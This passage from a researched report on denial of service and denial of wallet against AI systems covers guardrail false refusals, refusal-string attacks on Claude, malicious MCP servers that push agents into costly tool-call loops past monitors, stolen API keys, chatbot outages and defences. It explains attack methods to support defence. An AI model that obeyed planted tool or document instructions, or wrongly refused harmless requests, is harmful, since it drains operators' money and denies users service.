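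A third technique makes the model replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but computers store it as a different character. If the model searches a database for a customer's name with the wrong letter in it, the search may find nothing, and an employee may conclude that the customer has no account. Vassilev and colleagues describe all these techniques as proofs of concept. All of them depend on the model following instructions in text it has retrieved, so training against prompt injection should make them less effective.

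Until 2026, attackers could make Anthropic's Claude models refuse legitimate requests by using a string of characters that Anthropic had published so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who got this string into a document, a log or a shared chat could stop Claude from answering. Applications often resend the whole conversation with each new message, so one occurrence could block every later request until somebody removed it.

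*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a first-person blog post, describes an automated Claude session that ended every time it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where somebody had placed a string that triggers refusals. Another post, *Blocking Claude*, explains how to put the string in web pages so that Claude ends any conversation in which it reads them. According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

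### False alarms in safety filters

Many services also use a separate filter, often called a guardrail, to check requests for harmful content. These filters sometimes block harmless requests even when nobody is attacking them. Shafran and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't answer a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content. In tests reported in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. Two other filters rejected one and three of the prompts, but they were worse at stopping attacks.

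Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how an attacker could cause such false alarms deliberately. The attacker changes the prompt template, a file on the victim's computer that the software uses to format each request, so that it adds a short piece of text to the victim's requests. To do this, the attacker must exploit a software flaw or trick the victim into installing a malicious template. An attacker with that much access could break the program instead, but a refusal that looks like an ordinary safety decision attracts less attention.

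The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard and three chat models that were themselves trained to refuse harmful requests. The harmless requests included general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The table shows the share of these requests that the models rejected.

| Filter or model | Attacker's knowledge | Text added at the end | Text added at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
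| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | Full | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

When attackers had full knowledge of the filter, the text they added to the end of a request averaged only 28 to 42 characters. Each newer version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the last, perhaps because its developers concentrated on catching harmful requests. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to refuse only 0.7% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Mao attribute GPT-4o's resistance to reasoning, but GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense, so the cause is unclear.

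An attacker who can fine-tune a model can also try to make it refuse harmless requests. Ten examples of harmless questions followed by refusals made GPT-3.5 reject 57% of harmless requests. Twenty examples with a trigger sentence raised this to 78% when the trigger was present. For GPT-4o, the rates were only 2% and 13%.

Two existing defences against adversarial text reduced the success of the attack on filters, but either one left the filters catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejecting more than 10% of harmless ones. Checking the template for unfamiliar text would be simpler, but victims may not think to do it.

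Later attacks used images and sound. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), slight changes to images made four models refuse at least 88% of requests they normally answered. *SteeringFrames* (2026) describes an extra image that made one open model refuse nearly everything, reducing its accuracy on questions about photographs from 81.5% to 1.5%. An added audio clip had a similar effect on another model. Users asking about a picture or recording can't avoid the problem by leaving it out.

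*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack that does not require access to the victim's computer. The attacker alters harmless pictures and shares them publicly, and anyone who submits one to a chatbot may trigger its filter. The attack succeeded 78–84% of the time on four filters, even though the attacker did not know what users would ask. Attackers can also interfere with a filter's training. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes poisoned data that makes a filter reject most questions about one subject, such as molecular biology, or any question that mentions a particular company.

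### Blocking or allowing when in doubt

When a check is uncertain or fails to finish, a system can either block the request, which engineers call failing closed, or allow it, which they call failing open. Suppose a filter estimates the probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let $C_h$ be the cost of answering a harmful request and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice on average when

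$$p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the system should block any request with an estimated probability of harm above 1%. But an attacker can then deny service by raising the estimate for a harmless request to just over 1%. A cut-off of 50% makes false alarms harder to cause, but lets through a harmful request that the filter rates at 40%. Moving the cut-off reduces one weakness but worsens the other, so reducing both requires a filter that is harder to manipulate.

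The costs depend on what the system does. A bank may reasonably hold a suspicious payment for an hour, but a hospital system that refuses a doctor's question about a drug dose could harm a patient. Developers who treat false alarms as a minor annoyance will set $C_r$ too low. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that the false-alarm rate is "an availability number", although not everyone counts a refusal as unavailability. Attackers can also slow down filters that reason. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that limiting this reasoning leaves the operator with the same choice whenever a check runs out of tokens.

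A RAG system can also discard a suspicious document and answer from the rest. This keeps the service available if the filter discards the right one. Li and colleagues found that screening every retrieved document increased TabooRAG's success rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 71.2%. They suggest that filters can remove genuine evidence while leaving the planted document in place.

Frichette recommends that applications detect a refusal, remove the text that may have caused it and try again. If that fails, the application can use a saved answer or pass the request to a person. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in refusals. Human review works well for occasional mistakes, but an attacker who causes thousands of false alarms can overwhelm the reviewers.

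## Agents and stolen access that run up the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker drives up the victim's usage charges until the service is unaffordable or the owner switches it off. The service can stay fast and accurate until then.

Many companies rent the models behind their products and pay the provider for every token. Extra work on a fixed set of machines makes everybody wait, but when use is metered and the cloud adds processors as demand grows, the work gets done and first shows up as a charge. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that this automatic expansion raises the cost further. Users may notice nothing until the budget runs out or the account reaches its quota, the provider's limit on one customer's use in a given period.

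Suppose a company's chatbot answers 10,000 requests a day, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Kumar and colleagues' GPT-5.5 Pro prices of $60 and $270 per million input and output tokens, one request costs

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 60 + 500 \times 270}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.195$$

and a day costs $1,950. If 1% of the requests use 50 times as many tokens, those 100 requests cost $9.75 each and the daily total rises to about $2,906, an increase of 49%. A monthly budget of $60,000, which would have covered ordinary use, runs out on day 21. A cheaper model would make all these sums smaller, but the bill would still grow by 49%.

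### A tool that keeps asking for another call

Agents can multiply costs much further, because one request from a user can lead to many responses from the model. The agent chooses a tool, sends it a request, reads the reply and decides what to do next. The agent's owner pays for the tokens at every step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anyone can offer a tool to agents by running an MCP server.

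Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied what a malicious server could do. Their attacker controls only the text the server gives the agent, such as the description of the tool's inputs and the messages it returns. When the agent calls the tool, the server withholds the result and requests another call. Each call has to include a long list whose only purpose is to use up tokens, and if the agent shortens the list, the server requests it again. After a set number of calls, the server returns the real result, and the agent can answer the user correctly.

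The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search to find effective wording. This method tries small edits to the text and runs more tests on the edits that look promising. With Qwen-3-32B, the search raised the average output from 37,425 tokens for a hand-written version to 65,273, and the attack's success rate from 51% to 81%.

The tests covered six models on two public collections of tasks, ToolBench (261 requests) and BFCL (203 requests), with each response capped at 16,384 tokens. The table shows the ToolBench results. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both made the long series of calls and completed the user's task. The last column shows how much the attack slowed an ordinary workload on the same machine.

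| Model | Output tokens, normal → attacked | Increase | Tasks completed normally | Successful attacks | Slowdown of other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315× | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102× | 95% | 81% | 61% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100× | 95% | 83% | 38% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483× | 91% | 81% | 41% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333× | 87% | 79% | 45% |
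| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66× | 90% | 84% | 65% |

The largest increase was on BFCL, where Mistral Large's output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. At the prices in the chatbot example, that output would cost about $15 instead of 2 cents. Zhou and colleagues call this a 658-fold increase in cost, but the figure counts only output tokens, so a bill that includes input would grow by a different factor. The multiples also depend heavily on how much a model normally writes. Seed-32B produced the most tokens under attack but had the smallest multiple.

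Energy use rose to between about 100 and 561 times its normal level. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, the total went from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159. That much electricity costs less than a dollar in most places, so the occupied processors matter more than the power. The peak share of cache memory in use rose from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and other work on the machine ran at about half its normal speed. The attack therefore takes some availability from other users as well as running up the bill. The machine had eight Nvidia H200 processors and was handling 25 requests at a time from the attack test, so a service in which only a few agents use the malicious tool would slow down less.

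The attack was also hard to detect. A filter for improbable text missed it, because the planted text was more predictable than some genuine tool descriptions. The researchers also asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety classifiers read the whole exchange. Each method flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The long lists look like a required part of using the tool, and they contain nothing harmful.

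These experiments used a simulated agent with prepared tool results and one tool per task, so the figures may not carry over to commercial agents. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same idea to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people actually use.

### Many short responses

An output cap limits only a single response, so an agent that makes *n* calls under a cap of *B* tokens can output up to *nB* tokens. Zhou and colleagues' attack used six calls, which allows 98,304 tokens at 16,384 per call, and Seed-32B averaged 90,298 on the BFCL benchmark.

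The input grows too, because an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with each call. If every step adds *a* tokens to the conversation, then over *n* calls the agent resends

$$\frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. For Qwen-3-32B, with about 10,900 tokens per step, that is roughly 163,000 input tokens. At the example prices they would add nearly $10 to an output charge of about $18. Zhou and colleagues treat this growth as a secondary effect, which is reasonable for six calls, but in a long chain it becomes the main cost.

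This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a coding agent keeps rerunning a test that fails because a file is missing, and each attempt adds 500 tokens of the agent's own writing and a 500-token error message. After 200 attempts, the agent has written 100,000 tokens, which cost $27. It has also sent earlier text back to the model, about 19.9 million tokens in total, which cost nearly $1,200. Stopping it after 100 attempts would have reduced that second cost to about $300. Some providers charge less for text they have already processed, but the cost still grows faster than the number of attempts.

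The threat list from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, covers badly controlled loops and expensive prompts in a single entry, *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*. Either can cost the owner the service by exhausting a token budget or causing the provider to limit the account, so it makes sense to guard against both with the same controls.

### Models run on somebody else's account

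Thieves can run up a bill without manipulating a model. A customer's software usually identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who obtains the key can use the models at the owner's expense. According to tianpan.co's *Token Amplification* (2026), a key for Google's Gemini that leaked in March 2026 produced a bill of $82,000 in 48 hours. The source is a personal blog, so the figure is weaker evidence than an invoice or a statement from Google. If it is right, the thieves spent about $1,700 an hour, and the total would pay to run the example chatbot for six weeks.

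Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation*, an incident record from a cloud-security company, describes how one group exploited a known flaw in a public server running Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and copied the cloud credentials they found there. The attackers then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account, sending test requests to find out which models the account could reach. They managed several stolen accounts with a reverse proxy, a program that passes requests along without revealing the credentials to the people sending them.

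The theft can also lock the owner out. The *Resource Hijacking* entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's separate catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, lists exhausted service quotas among the effects, along with the charges. If a thief uses up the account's per-minute or daily quota, the provider rejects the owner's own requests, even if the owner has plenty of money. The thief probably doesn't want this, since neither of them can use a blocked account, so the loss of availability is a side effect of the theft rather than a deliberate denial of service.

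Some thieves resell the access they steal. The website insidejob, which reproduces ATLAS entries, describes commercial proxy services that sell access to AI models, some of it through stolen accounts. Customers can use these services to copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. A stolen key can therefore lead to a large bill, a blocked account and a copied model.

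### One category or three

OWASP, a software-security foundation, groups outages, denial of wallet and the copying of a model through its answers into one category, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The category applies to any application that lets users run a model excessively and without control. OWASP's first list of risks for applications built on language models had separate entries for "Model Denial of Service" and "Model Theft". SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions* (2026) explains that the 2025 list no longer has them as separate entries.

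OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026 and says it covers a wider range of threats and includes research based on thousands of real incidents. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the entry, reports that the emphasis has moved from denial of service to unequal costs. Attackers can cause "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", for example by using stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the category still includes copying.

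The ranking is based mostly on opinion. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of it and a collection of 7,714 incidents for one quarter. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which may well miss cases where a company simply received a large bill.

MITRE ATLAS lists these harms separately. *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests, and inputs that need a lot of useless computation, when the aim is to degrade or stop a service. *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to harm the victim financially, and has three subdivisions. *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of ordinary requests. *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers smaller numbers of requests that each take a lot of computation, including sponge examples. *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers agents that make needless tool calls or keep delegating tasks to themselves. *Exfiltration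 via AI Inference API* covers copying a model and extracting private training data.

| Harm | ATLAS entry | What the victim loses | When the service stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Denial of AI Service | Users' access | At once |
| Runaway charges | Cost Harvesting | Money | When the budget, quota or hardware runs out |
| Copying | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Exclusive control of the model | Never |

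A sponge example could belong in either of the first two rows, depending on whether the attacker wanted to stop the service or raise its costs, and the victim usually can't tell which. The definition of Cost Harvesting also excludes people who steal computing power for their own use. This helps explain why insidejob's *Cost Harvesting* rates the technique as feasible but not publicly demonstrated, although stolen keys have already led to large bills.

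The argument for OWASP's grouping is that the same missing control can allow all three harms. Limiting how much each customer can use makes it harder to overload the service, run up the bill or collect enough answers to copy the model. A single checklist entry is also easier to act on than three.

The argument against grouping these harms in one category is that a measure that helps with one can worsen another. OWASP recommends adding capacity automatically to handle varying demand, which can prevent an outage but also lets an attacker run up a larger bill. A strict spending cap limits the bill but can cause an outage once it is reached. Copying a model has little in common with either harm, since the service keeps running and its owner may even be paid for every answer. Two of OWASP's recommendations for the category, watermarking outputs and hiding the model's token probabilities, protect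 against copying but do nothing to keep a service running. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, map the whole OWASP category to "Resource Exhaustion and Economic DoS", which leaves copying out and is the more useful reading for questions about availability.

### Budgets for each task

The most direct defence against a long chain of calls is a budget that covers the whole task. Microsoft's *TokenOps* describes software that records every call an agent makes and adds it to a running total. When a policy requires it, the software can change the next call (for example, by switching to a cheaper model) or halt the run and refuse all further calls.

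Keeping an exact total of spending is harder when many processes work on the same run. Checking a shared total before each call adds a short delay. By default, Microsoft's system checks a local copy and updates the shared total after the call, so a run can go somewhat over budget. If 50 processes each made one last call of 16,384 output tokens, the overrun would be about $220 at the example prices. That is probably acceptable for a large company, but not for somebody with a $20 budget.

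Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and tool calls per session. The limits reduced the maximum loss, but for most models the attack still succeeded at a high rate and used as much of the allowance as it could. Normal tasks in their experiments averaged at most 1,298 output tokens, so a limit of 5,000 would have cut the attack's output by more than 90%. But those tasks were short and used a single tool. Real coding work can need far more tokens, and an agent that halts halfway may leave files in a broken state. As with reasoning budgets, the operator has to set different limits for different kinds of work.

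Prompt Security's *Denial of Wallet in AI* also recommends hard limits on retries and on chain depth, meaning how many times in a row agents can pass work to other agents. A depth limit isn't enough by itself. If each agent splits its task into five and the limit is four levels, one request can still start 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 further tasks, so all of them need to share one budget.

The operator can avoid some attacks by controlling which tool servers agents may use and by comparing the number of calls with what the same tool normally needs. OWASP (2026) has taken on an Agent Control Standard, meant to help developers enforce security rules while an agent is running.

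### Spending alarms and keys that expire

A spending alarm warns the owner of unusual charges, but someone has to respond to it. At $1,700 an hour, an alarm that goes off at midnight and isn't answered until eight in the morning lets the bill grow by more than $13,000. A hard cap stops the spending without anyone having to respond. AATMF, another catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates alarms and caps together as critical.

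However, an attacker can use a cap on the whole account to shut the service down. Suppose the example company, which normally spends $1,950 a day, sets a daily cap of $4,000. About 130 requests that each generate 60,000 output tokens would use up the rest of the cap, and every customer would lose the service until the next day. Separate caps for each user, key and task confine the damage, as long as the attacker can't easily create more accounts. The owner can then set the cap for the whole account much higher, as a last resort.

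Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. If the leaked Gemini key had expired after an hour, the loss would have been about $1,700 at the same rate. Owners can also restrict each key to the models and amount of use its software needs. Neither measure helps much if the thief still controls the server that receives the new keys, as the attackers in Wiz's record might have. The owner therefore has to repair the server before replacing the credentials.

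## Outages of public chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Users see much the same error message whatever the cause of a chatbot outage. A service is overloaded when requests arrive faster than it can process them. This can happen because attackers send junk traffic, because a new product attracts many customers, or because a fault reduces the number of requests the service can handle. Other faults, such as a broken login system, stop a service that has plenty of capacity.

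### Floods of junk traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic to one target at once, so the operator can't stop the attack by blocking a single address. The attack can make a chatbot unavailable by overloading its network connection or the web servers in front of the model, even if none of the traffic reaches the model itself.

OpenAI reported signs of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack in November 2023. According to its incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), engineers began investigating at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time on 8 November and announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages had returned by 5:23 p.m. At 7:49 p.m. the company attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It declared the incident resolved the next afternoon, about 25 hours after the first entry.

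The attack was hard to recognise because OpenAI had just announced several new products. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, initially suggested that interest in them was causing the outages, according to The Stack. OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake when ChatGPT first launched, taking a rush of real users for a DDoS attack.

OpenAI didn't identify an attacker in its log, but a grand jury later alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) that a group called Anonymous Sudan attacked OpenAI's servers on 7 and 8 November, and a site for the chatbot Grok two months later. The group claimed the ChatGPT attack on Telegram at the time and demanded that OpenAI admit it was a DDoS attack. It also sold its attack tools. The two Sudanese men charged had been in custody since March 2024, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Some observers had suspected that the group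 was a front for a government, but the security company CrowdStrike considers the indictment strong evidence against this. The charges are allegations, though the dates match those of the outages.

Much less is known about the attacks on the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2025) began investigating problems on the evening of 27 January 2025, a week after releasing its R1 reasoning model. Shortly after midnight it blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and temporarily limited new registrations, though existing users could still log in. It closed the incident on 8 February without identifying an attacker or a method. It didn't respond to questions about the source of the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

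*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the security company NSFOCUS, describes five waves of attack traffic between 20 and 27 January, and two more on 28 January after DeepSeek had moved to a new network address. These were reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends small requests to unrelated servers and gives the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The waves lasted about half an hour to an hour on average, but DeepSeek's incident stayed open for nearly 12 days, so the attacks probably don't explain all of the disruption unless NSFOCUS missed a lot of traffic. Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Magazine UK that DeepSeek might simply have been unable to handle its legitimate users.

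XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, believes DeepSeek's attackers hired botnets, which are networks of infected devices, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* dates the involvement of one botnet, RapperBot, to February 2025. In August 2026, RapperBot's American operator agreed to plead guilty to aiding computer intrusions, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported. The plea agreement describes attacks both for his own benefit and for paying customers, so even if RapperBot did attack DeepSeek, that would not show who ordered the attack.

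The locations of the machines involved don't help much to identify the attackers either. NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure to the United States, but in a reflection attack the traffic comes from other people's servers. XLab found that all the addresses used to guess DeepSeek users' passwords were American, but half belonged to VPNs, which hide a user's real location, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. NSFOCUS's suggestion that the attacks were part of a geopolitical contest is speculation.

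### Too many users or too few machines

On 21 January 2026, some customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API got errors and slow responses for nearly an hour and a half. Anthropic blamed "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand" and said it had fixed the problem by adding servers (*Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2026). It added them within an hour of starting to investigate, so it probably had spare processors and had assigned too few to this model.

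A week earlier, Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 had produced errors for about four hours because a software update temporarily reduced the number of requests Anthropic could serve, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). ChatGPT's website had a similar problem on 14 July, when many users couldn't load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes. A routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of OpenAI's available capacity (OpenAI, 2026). To users, both incidents would have looked like a surge in demand.

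A small shortage can cause long delays because waiting times rise steeply as a system approaches full load, as in the queue example for reasoning models.

### A bad update on 3 February 2026

A fault at OpenAI began at 12:12 p.m. Pacific time on 3 February 2026, when the company changed how its production systems stored and read their settings. According to OpenAI (2026), the change introduced an unexpected type of data and caused errors in services that relied on those settings. Many people couldn't log in, create accounts or hold conversations. The change had passed internal tests, but the production systems behaved differently. Engineers disabled the change, and most regions recovered within an hour, but one took almost three hours.

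Recovery was slower there because apps kept retrying failed logins. Suppose an app tries up to three more times after a failure, and each attempt fails with probability *p*. The average number of attempts per login is

$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3$$

If a client retries each failed request up to three times, it makes an average of 1.01 attempts per request when 1% of attempts fail. When 90% fail, the average is about 3.4, so the servers receive more than three times the usual traffic when they are least able to handle it. OpenAI said it would add circuit breakers, which temporarily stop requests to a failing system so that it can recover.

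Incompatible settings caused further outages that summer. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 25 July, engineers removed a faulty configuration and restored service, but an automated system reinstalled it and caused a second outage. On 19 August, a mismatch between two configurations stopped some people from signing in for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026).

### No outage traced to crafted inputs

None of the providers blamed the incidents described here on inputs designed to use a lot of computation, like those in the laboratory studies. The attacks NSFOCUS recorded against DeepSeek were floods of network traffic, which would work equally well against a shop's or newspaper's website. An attacker who can rent a botnet has little need to search for unusual prompts. The laboratory results don't show that such prompts could bring down a large service, since ThinkTrap overloaded only the researchers'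 own small server.

This is fairly weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Anthropic's explanation of the 21 January outage is only three sentences long, and a shortage of capacity could come from unusually long answers as well as from more customers. To tell the difference, a provider would have to compare the computation used per request with normal levels, and public incident reports rarely include those figures.

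### Counting complaints

Ookla, an internet-measurement company, tried to measure whether outages were becoming more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports the results. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports submitted to Downdetector, a website where people report trouble with online services. The reports covered six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms) over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

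The four AI services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2. If two services had trouble on the same date, that counted as two days.

Part of the increase probably reflects Claude's growth. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so about 40% of the days used to calculate its median had close to zero reports. As more people began using Claude, even modest problems could produce more than ten times the median number of reports. ChatGPT had a much larger audience from the start, so it needed far more reports to pass its threshold. It accounted for four of the five largest days for AI services in the data, including one with about 68,000 reports.

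The number of user reports depends on how many people use a service and how many of them complain, so it doesn't measure downtime. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, although Claude's main incident lasted almost an hour longer. Gemini received around 500 reports without any official outage.

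The reports don't show causes either, and a user whose home internet has failed may blame the chatbot. Automated monitoring gives better evidence of when a service is failing. For example, ThousandEyes continuously monitors thousands of online services, and its *Anthropic Outage Analysis* (2026) describes server errors and timeouts it detected on Claude's API on 23 June.

### Uptime in hours

Providers usually summarise their reliability as measured availability, or uptime:

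$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{working time}}{\text{total time}}$$

Over 30 days, 99.9% uptime means about 43 minutes of downtime, and 99.5% means about 3.6 hours. The table shows official figures for 90-day periods. The September figures come from Notebookcheck, and the June figures come from Anthropic's status page (2026).

| Service | 90 days ending | Uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
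| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| claude.ai | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |

Claude's uptime improved over the summer, but it was still below ChatGPT's. These uptimes are averages across all models and types of customer, so someone who depends on one model may have had much lower uptime.

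The figures also depend on what counts as downtime. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which tracks the company's status page, shows at least one open incident during 371 of the 720 hours in June 2026. If all those hours had counted as downtime, Anthropic's uptime for the 90 days to 26 August would have been at most 83%. Anthropic (2026) gives an official figure of 99.36% for claude.ai. Many incidents affect only one feature, or stay open while engineers check that a repair has worked, so 83% would be far too low, though 99.36% would be too high for someone who needed the broken feature.

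A published uptime figure measures past uptime and doesn't guarantee future uptime. Providers make that guarantee in a service-level agreement, a contract that sets a minimum uptime and usually gives the customer credit towards future bills if the provider misses it. These contracts often exclude planned maintenance or count only certain kinds of error, so a customer needs to read the definition of downtime as well as the percentage. The credit may also be much smaller than the customer's losses.

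Uptime figures miss other problems too. A service can count as available even when the first token takes 30 seconds to appear, answers stop halfway, or users reach their message limits sooner than before. A provider short of processors could also switch users to a smaller, weaker model without lowering its uptime figure. Fortune (2026) covered complaints about declining performance in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the decline had specific technical causes, which it had fixed, but also called computing power "a constraint across the entire industry".

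An operator could capture more of this by counting requests instead of minutes, and reporting the share that received a complete answer within a set time. This would also give more weight to outages at busy times. A 43-minute outage when traffic is three times the average affects about 0.3% of the month's requests, although uptime is still 99.9%.

### Filters, spare machines and second providers

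The usual defence against a flood is to filter traffic before it reaches the service, but filters can also block legitimate traffic. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT and other products. Soon after service began to recover, the provider's automatic DDoS protection began discarding traffic and caused a second disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). Full recovery took another three hours. OpenAI said it would work with the provider on more precise filtering and clearer warnings.

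It also planned to make more of its services able to run from several regions, which requires spare capacity. If a service runs in *N* equal regions and has to survive the loss of one, each region can normally use at most

$$\frac{N-1}{N}$$

of its capacity. With two regions, half the machines are spare, and with five, a fifth are. That is expensive when processors are scarce. Spare machines help with surges in demand and regional failures, but not if the same faulty settings reach every region.

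When there isn't enough capacity for everyone, an operator can give some users priority. DeepSeek's limit on new registrations protected existing users. Many services could also serve paying customers first, which would keep the service running for hospitals and businesses but leave free users with more of the downtime. During the 3 February outage, ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans were worst affected, although OpenAI didn't say whether it had planned this.

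Customers can protect themselves by arranging access to a second provider. If two services each have 99.5% uptime and fail independently, both will be down for only about one minute in 30 days:

$$0.005 \times 0.005 \times 43{,}200 \approx 1.1 \text{ minutes}$$

But providers may rely on the same data centres or cloud companies. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each service's downtime, both will be down together for about 22 minutes. On 3 September 2026, services from SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic failed at nearly the same time. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

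Customers can't easily find out which infrastructure two providers share. Notebookcheck recommends keeping a small model on one's own computer, which works without an internet connection but gives weaker answers. A company that uses AI agents has to test its instructions and tools with the backup model in advance, since they may work differently with it.

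## Which cases count, and how the two stages differ

People disagree about which of these eight cases are failures of availability because they expect different things of an available system. On a narrow reading, the system only has to respond. On a timely reading, it has to respond reliably and in time. On a broad reading, its responses also have to be usable.

All three readings have support. *Hacking AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the narrow reading. It describes integrity attacks as causing systems to make mistakes and availability attacks as causing them to stop functioning. US law defines availability in terms of timely and reliable access, and the word "usable" in the ISO/IEC definition supports the broad reading.

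The table shows when each case counts as a failure. The requirements are cumulative, so any case that counts as a failure on a narrower reading also counts as one on a broader reading.

| Case | Narrow: no response | Timely: late or unreliable | Broad: unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned spam filter, or language model that writes gibberish | No | No | Yes |
| Sabotaged training run | If jobs stop | If jobs stop or stall | Yes |
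| Inputs that slow a translator | No | If other users wait | If other users wait |
| Model trained to be slow or never to stop | No | If answers are late | If answers are late or run on |
| Reasoning made too long | If requests time out | If answers are late | If answers are late or cut off |
| Legitimate requests refused | If the reply is empty | If the reply is empty | Yes |
| Bills run up by agents or thieves | Once the budget or quota runs out | Once the budget or quota runs out | Once the budget or quota runs out |
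| Outages of public chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many entries are conditional because a technique that could deny service doesn't always do so. The test on Azure's translator, for example, didn't show that other users lost service. Sponge poisoning mostly wastes electricity, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that extra energy use can drain a phone's battery, making everything on the phone unavailable.

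The readings differ most over poisoned models and refusals, where the system replies promptly but the reply is no use.

### When errors make a system unavailable

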